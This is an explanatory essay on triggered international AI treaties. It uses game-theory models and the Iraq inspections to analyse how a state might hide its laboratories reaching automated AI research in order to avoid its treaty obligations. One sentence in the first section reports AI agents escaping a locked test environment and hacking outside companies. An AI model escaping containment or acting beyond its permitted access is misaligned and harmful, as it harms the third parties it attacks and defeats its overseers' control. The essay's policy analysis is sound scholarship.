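# Hiding an AI milestone to avoid treaty obligations

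## What a triggered AI agreement is and how its trigger could fail to fire

A triggered AI agreement is an international agreement whose main obligations stay inactive until AI reaches a stated level of capability or use, called the milestone. The trigger is the clause that activates the obligations, and the crossing is the event of reaching the milestone, whether or not anyone else knows of it. Such agreements have so far only been proposed. Their obvious weakness is that the state where the crossing happens may be the only party that knows of it, and may prefer not to disclose it.

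The milestone here is AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little human help. It attracts attention because AI systems that can design and run the experiments that lead to better AI systems could create a feedback loop, sharply speeding up progress. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, aims for a true automated researcher by March 2028. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. It is much less clear whether progress would then accelerate greatly. Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its recent models improving faster than before, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

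That uncertainty is a large part of the argument for waiting. A government that doubts research automation will amount to much gives up little by promising to act if it does, and a government that fears it gets a promise of action it could not get today. IFP similarly suggest that concrete thresholds could let people with different forecasts strike a bargain. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, William MacAskill's research note for Forethought, adds that the warning signs would be plainer by then, so more leaders would take them seriously, and that better AI could help with the negotiations. A threshold also turns a gradual process into a date on which politicians can act.

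A reader commenting on the note gave a more cynical version of this argument, that some countries might offer larger concessions because they expect never to have to honor them. A state that signed with that expectation would have a strong reason to look for a way out when the milestone arrived.

### One agreement, step by step

Suppose two countries, A and B, sign a treaty. (The countries and all the numbers are invented.) The milestone is the point at which AI systems do nine-tenths of the research and engineering work at any one laboratory. From the day they sign, each country must run an agreed test at its leading laboratories every three months and tell the other within fourteen days if a laboratory reaches the milestone. The treaty imposes no other obligations yet, so both countries can train models of any size.

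Two years later, a laboratory in A crosses the threshold. The staff already suspect it because they have been giving the AI whole projects and checking less and less of its work. The next quarterly test confirms it with a score of 92 per cent. The laboratory's managers tell a ministry, the ministry tells the foreign office, and A notifies B. The dormant articles then take effect in both countries. Inspectors enter the large data centres within thirty days, and both sides freeze training runs above an agreed size while they negotiate next steps.

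A has made an odd strategic move by telling a rival that it is ahead, just when being ahead may be worth most, and by letting foreign inspectors into the buildings that house the work behind its lead. This illustrates the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection strong enough to prove compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets.

News of the crossing also had to pass through several parties, and the first of them, the AI company, could have failed to pass it on. IFP found that much of the crucial information about research automation stays inside the companies, and that American law requires them to disclose very little of it. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither requires anything specific to automated research.

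Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. On IFP's reading, neither state law would have compelled OpenAI to disclose this. A laboratory handing its research over to its own models would be harder to detect, because it has no victims who may notice, as a break-in does.

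American officials do act on capability findings when they have them. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay and restrict GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. But those models were meant for customers, and a laboratory can automate its research with a model it never releases. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would partly close this gap by requiring companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This requirement is close to a domestic version of A's duty to B. Without something like it, A's government could miss its fourteen-day deadline because it didn't know the milestone had been reached. A government with closer ties to its laboratories would probably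 learn sooner, and would then decide for itself whether to hide the milestone.

### Six ways the obligations can fail to begin

Covert defection means breaking an agreement in secret while claiming to keep it. Open reneging means publicly refusing to carry out an obligation that has become active. There are several other ways A's inspections and limits might never start, some of which fall between these two.

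| What happens | What A does | Is it covert defection? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the result | Knows of the crossing and reports nothing, or reports a false figure | Yes |
| Not measuring | Skips the test, or runs it so weakly that the model falls short | Yes, if the treaty requires a proper test; otherwise borderline |
| Reading the definition narrowly | Decides that the laboratory's work does not meet the wording | Borderline |
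| Disputing the evidence | Rejects B's evidence of a crossing | Borderline; yes, if A knows the evidence is right |
| Withdrawing lawfully | Gives notice and leaves the treaty | No, unless A hid a crossing before its exit took effect |
| Open reneging | Admits the crossing and refuses the inspectors | No, the breach is public |

A could avoid measuring a crossing fairly easily, without forging any results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which changing the wording of the prompts can significantly alter a score. A could let its laboratory run the test half-heartedly but appear honest, and B would struggle to prove that the laboratory could have tried harder. A's government could also choose not to ask about the results, and then say truthfully that it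 knew of no crossing.

Whether the narrow reading is available depends on how the clause is drafted. IFP defines fully automated AI research as research in which AI systems run the entire process, and automated research as any use of AI to accelerate it. A treaty would have to draw its line somewhere in the wide range between the two. If the milestone requires AI to run the entire process, a laboratory can stay below it indefinitely by having one employee approve each week's experiments. If the milestone is a percentage, lawyers can dispute what it is a percentage of. A laboratory might also automate nearly all of its programming, leave people to choose which experiments are worth running, and sincerely believe it had not crossed the line. The most important factor is whether A tells B how it reads the clause. If it does, they have a legal dispute, but if A keeps both its reading and its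 figures to itself, B is no better informed than if A had lied.

Some accusations will be false alarms, so any sensible treaty has to let the accused dispute the evidence. But a state that is lying can give the same answers as an innocent one. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Similarly, if a model passed tests of research automation, A could always say that real research is messier than test tasks. Forethought proposes that a panel of leading experts decide whether the threshold has been crossed, using benchmarks only as guidelines. This settles who makes the final decision, but the panel would still need data held in the laboratories.

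Lawful withdrawal has precedent in arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a party to leave on three months' notice. A government whose laboratory expects to reach the milestone could give notice early enough to leave the agreement first. B would lose the agreement but would at least get a warning, which the other routes don't provide.

On open reneging, Forethought consider the objection that a front-runner will not want to pause because it can take all the power by charging ahead. They reply in part that a pause makes other countries less likely to steal the model, cut off supplies or attack first. This is a fair reason not to refuse in public, but a much weaker reason not to hide the milestone, since rivals can only threaten a lead they know about.

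### How a hidden crossing differs from breaking a ban

The alternative to a trigger is a standing ban, which applies from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that a monitored run would need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The agreement is meant to halt development before AI can automate AI research, so its limits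 would already apply before a triggered agreement took effect.

To cheat on such a ban at scale, a state needs an undeclared site, which is a facility it has kept off the list the agreement requires, and it has to supply that site with chips and electricity. The other side can look for the site with inspectors and with national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception.

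Country A's data centres are legal and well known, and they look much the same the day after the crossing as the day before. The crossing itself is allowed, and A breaches the agreement only if the fourteenth day passes without a report. To prove the breach, B has to show what the AI systems inside a laboratory can do, and perhaps also what A's officials knew and when. This seems bound to lower the detection probability, the chance that another party learns of a hidden violation within a stated period. It also makes timely detection harder, meaning discovery early enough for a response to deny the violator most of the gain. If automated research compressed years of progress into months, finding out after half a year might be nearly useless.

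The contrast is imperfect. Scher and colleagues would also ban some research into algorithms, which needs far less hardware than a large training run and is therefore harder to detect. The drafters of a triggered agreement could also require declarations and inspections from the first day, leaving only the limits inactive until the trigger fires. That would make a crossing harder to hide, but it would also remove some of what made the agreement easy to sign.

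### What people have actually proposed

Most of the proposals are standing restrictions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled in part on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation begins at training runs of between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and compute is the most popular measure largely because outsiders can detect and count it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an American–Chinese deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Secrecy is a problem for this kind of plan too. One commenter on the scenario considered a variant with officials of both countries stationed in each other's laboratories, and asked how the deal would survive if both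 governments learned of a very efficient algorithm that either could run without the other knowing.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Audits begin once a model exceeds a compute threshold, and a pause follows only if AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) find the risk unacceptable. The auditor, not the developer, therefore decides whether the pause is triggered. But they note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. In that case, the first body to learn that a model poses an unacceptable risk would again belong to the state with the most reason to hide it.

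Forethought's convention is the clearest case of a trigger. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the expert panel declared the threshold crossed. It would use the month to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and many other issues. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. Strictly speaking, this is a unilateral promise with an invitation to other countries, and the author presents it as work in progress. It also assumes that the United States leads by clearly more than a month. The panel should declare the crossing before any one country has far greater power than the rest, while other countries can still make effective threats against the leader. If a crossing stayed hidden for long, the declaration would come too late.

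IFP's version is more cautious. It wants an American government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write "if-then" guidelines under which government and companies would consider moving researchers and chips towards safety work and wider use of existing AI if automated research passes a risk threshold. It does not recommend that anyone commit to a particular set of guidelines. It also suggests preparatory talks with China on harmonising the two countries' guidelines and on which verification technologies each would use and in what contexts. IFP's report responds to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use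 and did not call for a slowdown now.

In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a triggered AI agreement in force anywhere, though the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these announcements set a milestone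 or a limit on AI research.

The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts. The White House wrote of "SI", for super intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI". The difference does no harm in an agreement to exchange views, but in a trigger clause it would make it easier for either government to read the definition narrowly.

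## Formal models of the choice to comply, refuse openly or hide

A government that learns its country has crossed an AI milestone has to decide whether to tell its rival. Political scientists have modelled a similar decision, in which a state considers arming in secret against a rival that would attack if it found out. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, used such a model to explain preventive wars, which a state starts to stop another from growing stronger. Much of the model also applies to hiding a milestone, though the downsides seem quite different.

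### Secret arming in the Debs–Monteiro model

The model has two states and two periods. In the first period one state, the target, decides whether to pay a cost k for new forces, which will be ready only in the second. Its rival then gets a signal. If the target has armed, the signal reveals this with probability p, the detection probability. If the signal shows nothing, the rival can't be sure whether the target has armed. The rival then either attacks, which stops any build-up, or offers a peaceful division of whatever the two states are disputing.

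Strength matters because a state will accept no smaller share in peace than it could expect to get by fighting. That expected share is w(0) at the target's present strength and w(1) after a successful build-up. In the first period, arming is worth δ[w(1) − w(0)] to the target, where δ is the weight it puts on the future.

If this gain is less than k, the target has no reason to arm even unobserved. If the gain is less than the cost of a preventive war, the rival won't fight over it, and the target can arm in full view. Secrecy matters when arming would pay if nobody noticed and the rival would attack if it had proof. The threat of attack then deters secret arming if

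(1 − p)δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k.

The left-hand side is the gain multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If the discounted gain is 100, p has to be at least 0.90 when k is 10 and at least 0.98 when k is 2.

These figures are so high partly because the target loses so little when the rival catches it. An attack leaves the target with w(0), the same as it would have got in a peace offer, so it loses only k. The required p is even higher in Debs and Monteiro's version with endless rounds, where the gain recurs every period but the target pays k only once. With a δ of 0.9, a cost of 10 then counts as only 1 against a recurring gain of 100, and the required p rises to 0.99.

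The condition also depends on the rival acting on proof of a breach. If country B did nothing after learning for certain that country A had passed the milestone, A would have no need to hide it, and better monitoring would only give B clearer evidence of the breach.

### Whether a crossing is cheap to hide

A state that wants a secret nuclear weapon has to build secret plants, and k is mostly their price. A laboratory that reaches the AI milestone has already bought its chips and trained its models, probably for commercial reasons, so it needs to build very little more. That suggests that k is closer to 2 than to 10 and that the required detection probability is close to 1.

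To hide the milestone, A would have to keep the laboratory's staff quiet, supply believable test scores every quarter and perhaps hold back products that would reveal the milestone. Holding back a product could cost a company a lot of money, but it may have planned to keep its best research model internal anyway. The formal models treat A as a single decision-maker, but in practice the government would need the cooperation of managers and engineers with their own interests. If they disagree with the decision, hiding becomes harder.

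A treaty can also deliberately increase the burden of hiding. According to a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, weapons inspections work by increasing the burden on a state that wants to cheat, which makes its promise not to arm credible. On this view, inspectors can be useful even if they never find anything, because the cheat has to work around them. For AI, the parties could require laboratories to run all large experiments on logged, inspected computers. A would then have to falsify the logs continuously or move the automated research to an undeclared site. If that raised k from 2 to 30, the required p would fall from 0.98 to 0.70.

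Moving the work would also reduce the gain. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's Plan A, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects. A country that hides a milestone normally avoids this handicap because it reaches the milestone on its best legal hardware. Inspections can impose these disadvantages only if they begin before the country reaches the milestone.

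### How weak signals lead to cheating and to attacks on innocent states

When p is too low to deter A, the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, with A sometimes cheating and B sometimes attacking without evidence. If B always treated silence as innocence, A would cheat. If A always cheated, B would ignore the silence and attack every time, which would make cheating pointless. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that inspection games, a wider family of models that covers tax audits as well as arms control, typically end in mixed strategies of this kind.

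Debs and Monteiro give formulas for both probabilities, where G is the discounted gain and F is the cost of a preventive war. The target arms with probability 1/(p + (1 − p)G/F). A rival that has seen no sign of arming keeps the peace with probability k/((1 − p)G). The table applies these formulas to the invented values G = 100, k = 10 and F = 50.

| Detection probability | Chance that the target arms | Chance that the rival attacks after seeing nothing | Share of attacks that hit an unarmed target |
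|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 80% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.90 or more | 0% | 0% | No attacks |

These percentages are not forecasts, but the pattern is informative. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 protects innocent states, since mistaken attacks become a much smaller share of the total. It does not reduce cheating, because the rival trusts silence more when its monitoring is better, which gives the target more to gain from exploiting that trust. Cheating continues until p reaches the threshold, then stops completely. A better monitoring system could therefore disappoint its funders if p remains below the threshold.

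Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. If an attack would set a state back many years, states arm less often, so a larger share of the attacks that still occur are mistakes.

Debs and Monteiro illustrate the model with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, they argue that American officials were not sure that Saddam Hussein was arming, but couldn't rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt in time. In a later exchange with the political scientist David Lake, *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, they hold that Washington treated a low-probability threat as if it were nearly certain. Lake thought that the administration was in fact convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. In a post on Duck of Minerva, he objected that the rational model misses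 much of the politics and decision-making behind the war. His objection is also a reason for caution in applying the model to AI, since a government convinced that its rival had reached the milestone might pay little attention to the quality of the evidence.

A government that was not hiding a milestone would find it hard to prove its innocence. "Commitment Problems and Preventive War", published by *Political Violence at a Glance*, points out that Iran insists its nuclear programme is peaceful, but would say the same if it were military. In the Debs–Monteiro model, a target that has not armed never sets off the signal, so every mistaken attack happens because the attacker does not trust the absence of a signal. Real tests of AI systems would also produce false alarms.

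B might also know about the crossing and still fear how A would use the new capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and a rival that may attack first because it doubts the leader's restraint. The leader can try to reassure the rival through costly signals, such as limiting its own freedom to act. A state that hides its crossing gives up most of these signals, because it can't promise to use gently a capability it denies having.

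### What the cheat loses when it is caught

A would have more to lose if the agreement were valuable to it. Debs and Monteiro consider whether a rival could secure a target's restraint by offering it more than w(0) in peace. This can work, but it can also fail, even between very patient states, because a more generous concession gives the rival more reason to attack and get the same disarmament without the concession.

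*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents the closest existing model to the AI case. Two countries have agreed to pause AI development while safety research continues, and each can keep to the pause or secretly advance. Both benefit from mutual restraint. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Monitoring may expose a secret advance in time for the rival to restart its own work, which reduces the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

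Cheating thus gains a country an extra 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it fails. The country is indifferent when the probability of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. This is far below the earlier example's 90 per cent because a caught cheat now loses the benefits of cooperation as well as its expenses. Gan stresses that deterrence in this sense is not the same as protection. At the threshold, 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed if anyone attempted them. A government that could not survive one successful secret advance would want far more monitoring than deterrence requires.

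The same 32 per cent also gets harder to achieve over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start but only 5.74 months two years later, and monitoring has to expose the cheating within that time. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. Monitoring has even less time when rivals are closely matched. A follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the countries are equally capable, one that cheats takes the lead at once, so the agreement can work only if a brief lead is not decisive.

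In Gan's model, a cheat breaks a pause that the other side is observing. If country A instead hides a crossing, the pause does not start and its rival keeps racing too, which makes hiding less attractive than it first appears. Gan values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4, gives a two-sided race a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, and deducts 0.8 from the payoff from racing. Even if secrecy guaranteed A full control, the race would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 A gets from a mutual pause. A would therefore do better to report the crossing even if nobody could discover it.

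That calculation extends Gan's numbers to a case the paper does not consider, and its result is sensitive to A's beliefs. If A was sure of winning the race and thought it carried less than a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would prefer to hide. A country that trusted its own engineers might well believe that.

### Comparing compliance, open refusal and hiding

Neither model includes open reneging as a separate choice. The comparison below adds it, using formulas and numbers invented for illustration.

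Complying is worth b, which covers the safety, trade and goodwill that A gets from a working agreement. Open reneging is worth g − s, where g is the gain from unrestricted AI work and s is the damage from the other side's response. Hiding is worth

(1 − p)(g + b) + p(ag − s − r) − c.

If nobody discovers the crossing, A gets both g and b. If someone does, A keeps only a, the share of the gain it secured before discovery, and suffers the response s plus a penalty r for deceit. In either case, A loses c from the hiding itself.

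Let b = 20, g = 60, s = 50, r = 10, c = 5 and a = 0.5. Complying is worth 20, open reneging is worth 10, and hiding is worth 75 − 110p, where p is the probability of detection. Hiding is the best choice at p = 0.30, where it is worth 42, but it is worth only 9 at p = 0.60. The table shows where the best choice changes, and what happens if discovery comes later or the response is weaker.

| Assumptions | Comply | Renege openly | Hide | Best choice for A |
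|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20 | 10 | 75 − 110p | Hide if p is below 0.50, otherwise comply |
| Later discovery (a = 0.9) | 20 | 10 | 75 − 86p | Hide if p is below about 0.64, otherwise comply |
| Weaker response (s = 20) | 20 | 40 | 75 − 80p | Hide if p is below about 0.44, otherwise renege openly |

In general, hiding beats complying when p is below

(g − c) / [(1 − a)g + b + s + r].

The Debs–Monteiro condition is the special case in which a, b, s and r are all zero. With g = 100 and c = 10, the formula again gives 0.90. The difference between 0.90 and 0.50 comes entirely from what A would suffer if discovered, either the loss of a valuable agreement or the harm from the response.

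The case with a = 0.9 roughly represents fast automated research, where A has most of what it wanted before anyone notices. The limit rises only to about 0.64 because A still faces the full response. That assumption may be too optimistic, since A's lead could already have made it immune to retaliation. In that case, s and r would fall to zero, and hiding would beat complying at any detection probability.

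Under the weaker response, a tougher sanction can lead A to hide a breach it would otherwise have made openly. Suppose p is 0.45. With s at 20, A reneges openly, so B knows about the breach. If B raises s to 50, open reneging becomes unattractive, but hiding is worth 25.5 to A and complying only 20. To get compliance, B would also have to improve detection or raise the penalty for deceit. Raising r from 10 to 40 in the base case lowers the limit from 0.50 to about 0.39, but this works only if B can prove that A lied.

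The formula probably overstates the benefit of hiding. It assumes that an undetected cheat receives all of b, including the safety that comes from both sides stopping, but neither side stops if the trigger never fires. If an undetected cheat received none of b, hiding would be worthwhile only when the probability of detection was below about 0.39.

### Whether states would want to cheat

All these calculations assume that A expects a large gain from carrying on. Some supporters of a strict agreement doubt this. They argue that governments would sign one only if they feared advanced AI, and that a government that fears it won't want to build it in secret either.

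*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) develops this idea for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In its example, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Even very imperfect verification could provide that much confidence.

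The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for defecting alone. If that payoff were 12, each state would want to cheat however much it trusted the other. *The Manhattan Trap* defends a low value on the grounds that racing risks war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. But it also describes a case in which a government that takes the danger seriously would still build superintelligence. The American government in this case is concerned with national survival, and it sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not.

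*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies how much states fear a catastrophe. Each of two states can pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, how far one state leads the other, how much the winner gains and how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible. When the harm from a catastrophe is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. When it is low, both race, especially if they are nearly level. In between, they may face a trust problem, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

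That last outcome is mildly encouraging for a trigger, since the leader is likely to cross first and would have reason to be honest about it. Problems might arise later, when the laggard crossed. They also find that states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence can be built. A crossing would be strong evidence that it can, so the government that knew of it might become keener to race just as its duty to report began.

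Roussel and colleagues also cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Public fear makes a pause more plausible, but it does not show what a government would do with a secret lead.

The main reply to the argument from fear is that fear affects where states set the limit more than whether they want to exceed it. Two frightened governments would agree on a low limit, but each could still gain some advantage by going slightly beyond it, while the other side shared the added danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model of the same trade-off, in which a defector improves its chance of winning the race but gives up the lower risk of catastrophe under the agreement. The agreement is most stable when defection improves that chance only a little. A trigger placed at the automation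 of AI research seems bad for stability, because a small step beyond it could bring a large lead.

The amount of fear needed to sustain a deal also depends on what each side can see. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario worried about an algorithm that either government could run in secret. The commenter thought the deal would then survive only if each government refused to run it for its own reasons, even though its rival might be cheating. The commenter called this possible but a significantly higher bar than the fear needed to support a deal that both sides can check.

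Very great fear of catastrophe can even weaken deterrence. In Gan's main example, a country that catches a cheat restarts its own programme because it values racing more than waiting. When Gan uses the scenario's estimate that a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting. Its threat to restart is then empty, and no amount of monitoring deters the cheat. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A state that knows it is less frightened than its partner could therefore put an agreement at risk.

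Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They say that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that American courts hold American companies to treaties while the Communist Party can excuse Chinese ones. They compare this with German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and hardware.

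The difference in legal systems is a serious point, because a government that controls its courts and press could probably hide a crossing at a lower c than one that does not. But Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence of what Beijing intends, and not all of their historical cases concern hiding. They acknowledge that the other parties knew of Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so s was low and better detection would not have helped. The Soviet record is more relevant, though Soviet motives need examining case by case.

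China's position as the laggard can also support the opposite conclusion. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's view that an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race, and that China shares some of the same worries about AI. A country that is behind benefits from an agreement that holds the leader back. It might also want to cheat, but it would have more to lose if the agreement collapsed.

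Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find the language of racing in Washington, where a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Roussel and colleagues, however, note that critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's roadmap is fairly weak evidence of whether its government would honour a treaty, and American companies have similar plans.

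Neither side of this dispute can tell what China intends from its public statements, so *Introducing Plan A* calls for an agreement that would be worth having even if the other party tried as hard as it could to cheat. The same standard has to apply to the United States. Dodge and Hochberg, who advise the US government to go as fast as possible, believe China is behind. If they are right, the US government will probably be the first to have to choose between reporting that it has reached the milestone and hiding it.

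## How the chance of detection affects trust in the agreement

Country B can trust an agreement without trusting country A if it would discover that A had secretly crossed the milestone soon enough to respond. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states don't simply prove that they aren't arming by letting the other side look. Its model shows when B can rely on its own spies and satellites, and why inspections often can't compensate when those are too weak.

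### When a deal works without inspections

In the model, A can try to arm and B can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. (Coe and Vaynman use the letters the other way round.) In the Debs–Monteiro model new forces arrive on schedule, but here A's secret effort may fail and need repeating. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Equivalent for a hidden crossing |
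|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next period compared with this one | The same |
| λ | Chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period | Chance that automated research gives A a decisive lead within one period |
| τ | Chance that B detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | Chance that B learns of the crossing before A has that lead |
| S | What both sides together gain from having a deal | Value of avoiding an unrestrained race |
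| k | Cost to A of one period's effort | Cost of one period's concealment |
| W | What A can expect once it has succeeded | What A could demand with a decisive lead |
| V | What A gets if B catches and punishes it | What A gets after the agreement collapses |

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman derive the condition by comparing what A gets from complying and from cheating. If A complies, it keeps its share of the deal, worth up to V + S. Cheating reduces its payoff by k and gives it a chance λ of getting W. If the attempt fails and B detects it, A is left with V. If B misses it, the deal continues for another period. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore A's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most A can lose, S, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

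Suppose the two countries are disputing something worth 100. Without a deal, B would get 60 and A would get 20, and they would waste the other 20 on fighting or arming, so S is 20. A successful secret effort would raise A's share from 20 to 80, so W − V is 60. If δ is 0.95 and k is 1, the chance of detection B needs depends heavily on how fast A can succeed.

| Chance of success per period (λ) | A's temptation | A's expected loss under perfect detection | Detection chance needed (τ) |
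|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 19 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 19 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 16.1 | 19 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 19 | No chance is high enough |

The 0.16 chance of detection in the top row seems surprisingly low because it covers only one period. If A kept cheating, it would face that risk again in every period, and B would catch it before it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time.

The bottom row breaks the model's assumption that each period is short, which makes λ and k small. Coe and Vaynman assume this so that an artificial timetable doesn't stop B from reacting. Under that assumption, they find that good enough monitoring can always support a deal if the monitoring doesn't harm A's security, even if A could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. If B learned of A's attempt at once, it could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

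A period here is roughly the time B needs to notice a violation and act on it. If automated research gave A an even chance of a decisive lead within that time, A would be in the bottom row, where progress is too fast for monitoring. B could improve its position by acting faster. If λ is 0.5 per quarter and B checks and responds every month instead, the chance that A succeeds between checks falls to about 0.21, and a detection chance of about 0.50 per month is then enough to deter A. But governments would have to agree on a response within weeks, which they seldom manage.

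The model also assumes that everyone learns of A's success immediately, because A wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A state that had secretly reached the milestone might prefer to stay quiet and keep benefiting from the agreement, so the formula probably understates the temptation to cheat.

### Iraq and the risks of openness

When B's own monitoring is too weak, A can let inspectors in, but then it faces the transparency–security trade-off. In the model, A can safely grant more access only until B would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild A than keep the deal. If B needs more access than A can safely give, they can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

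Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons Iraq did not have.

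Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself, according to an argument that draws on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

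Debs and Monteiro argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq was not pursuing such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors with permanent access to every site could have proved it, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did so at modest cost. But the Survey Group did its work after Iraq's government had fallen. Its success shows that full access would have settled the question, but not that any Iraqi government could have granted that access and survived.

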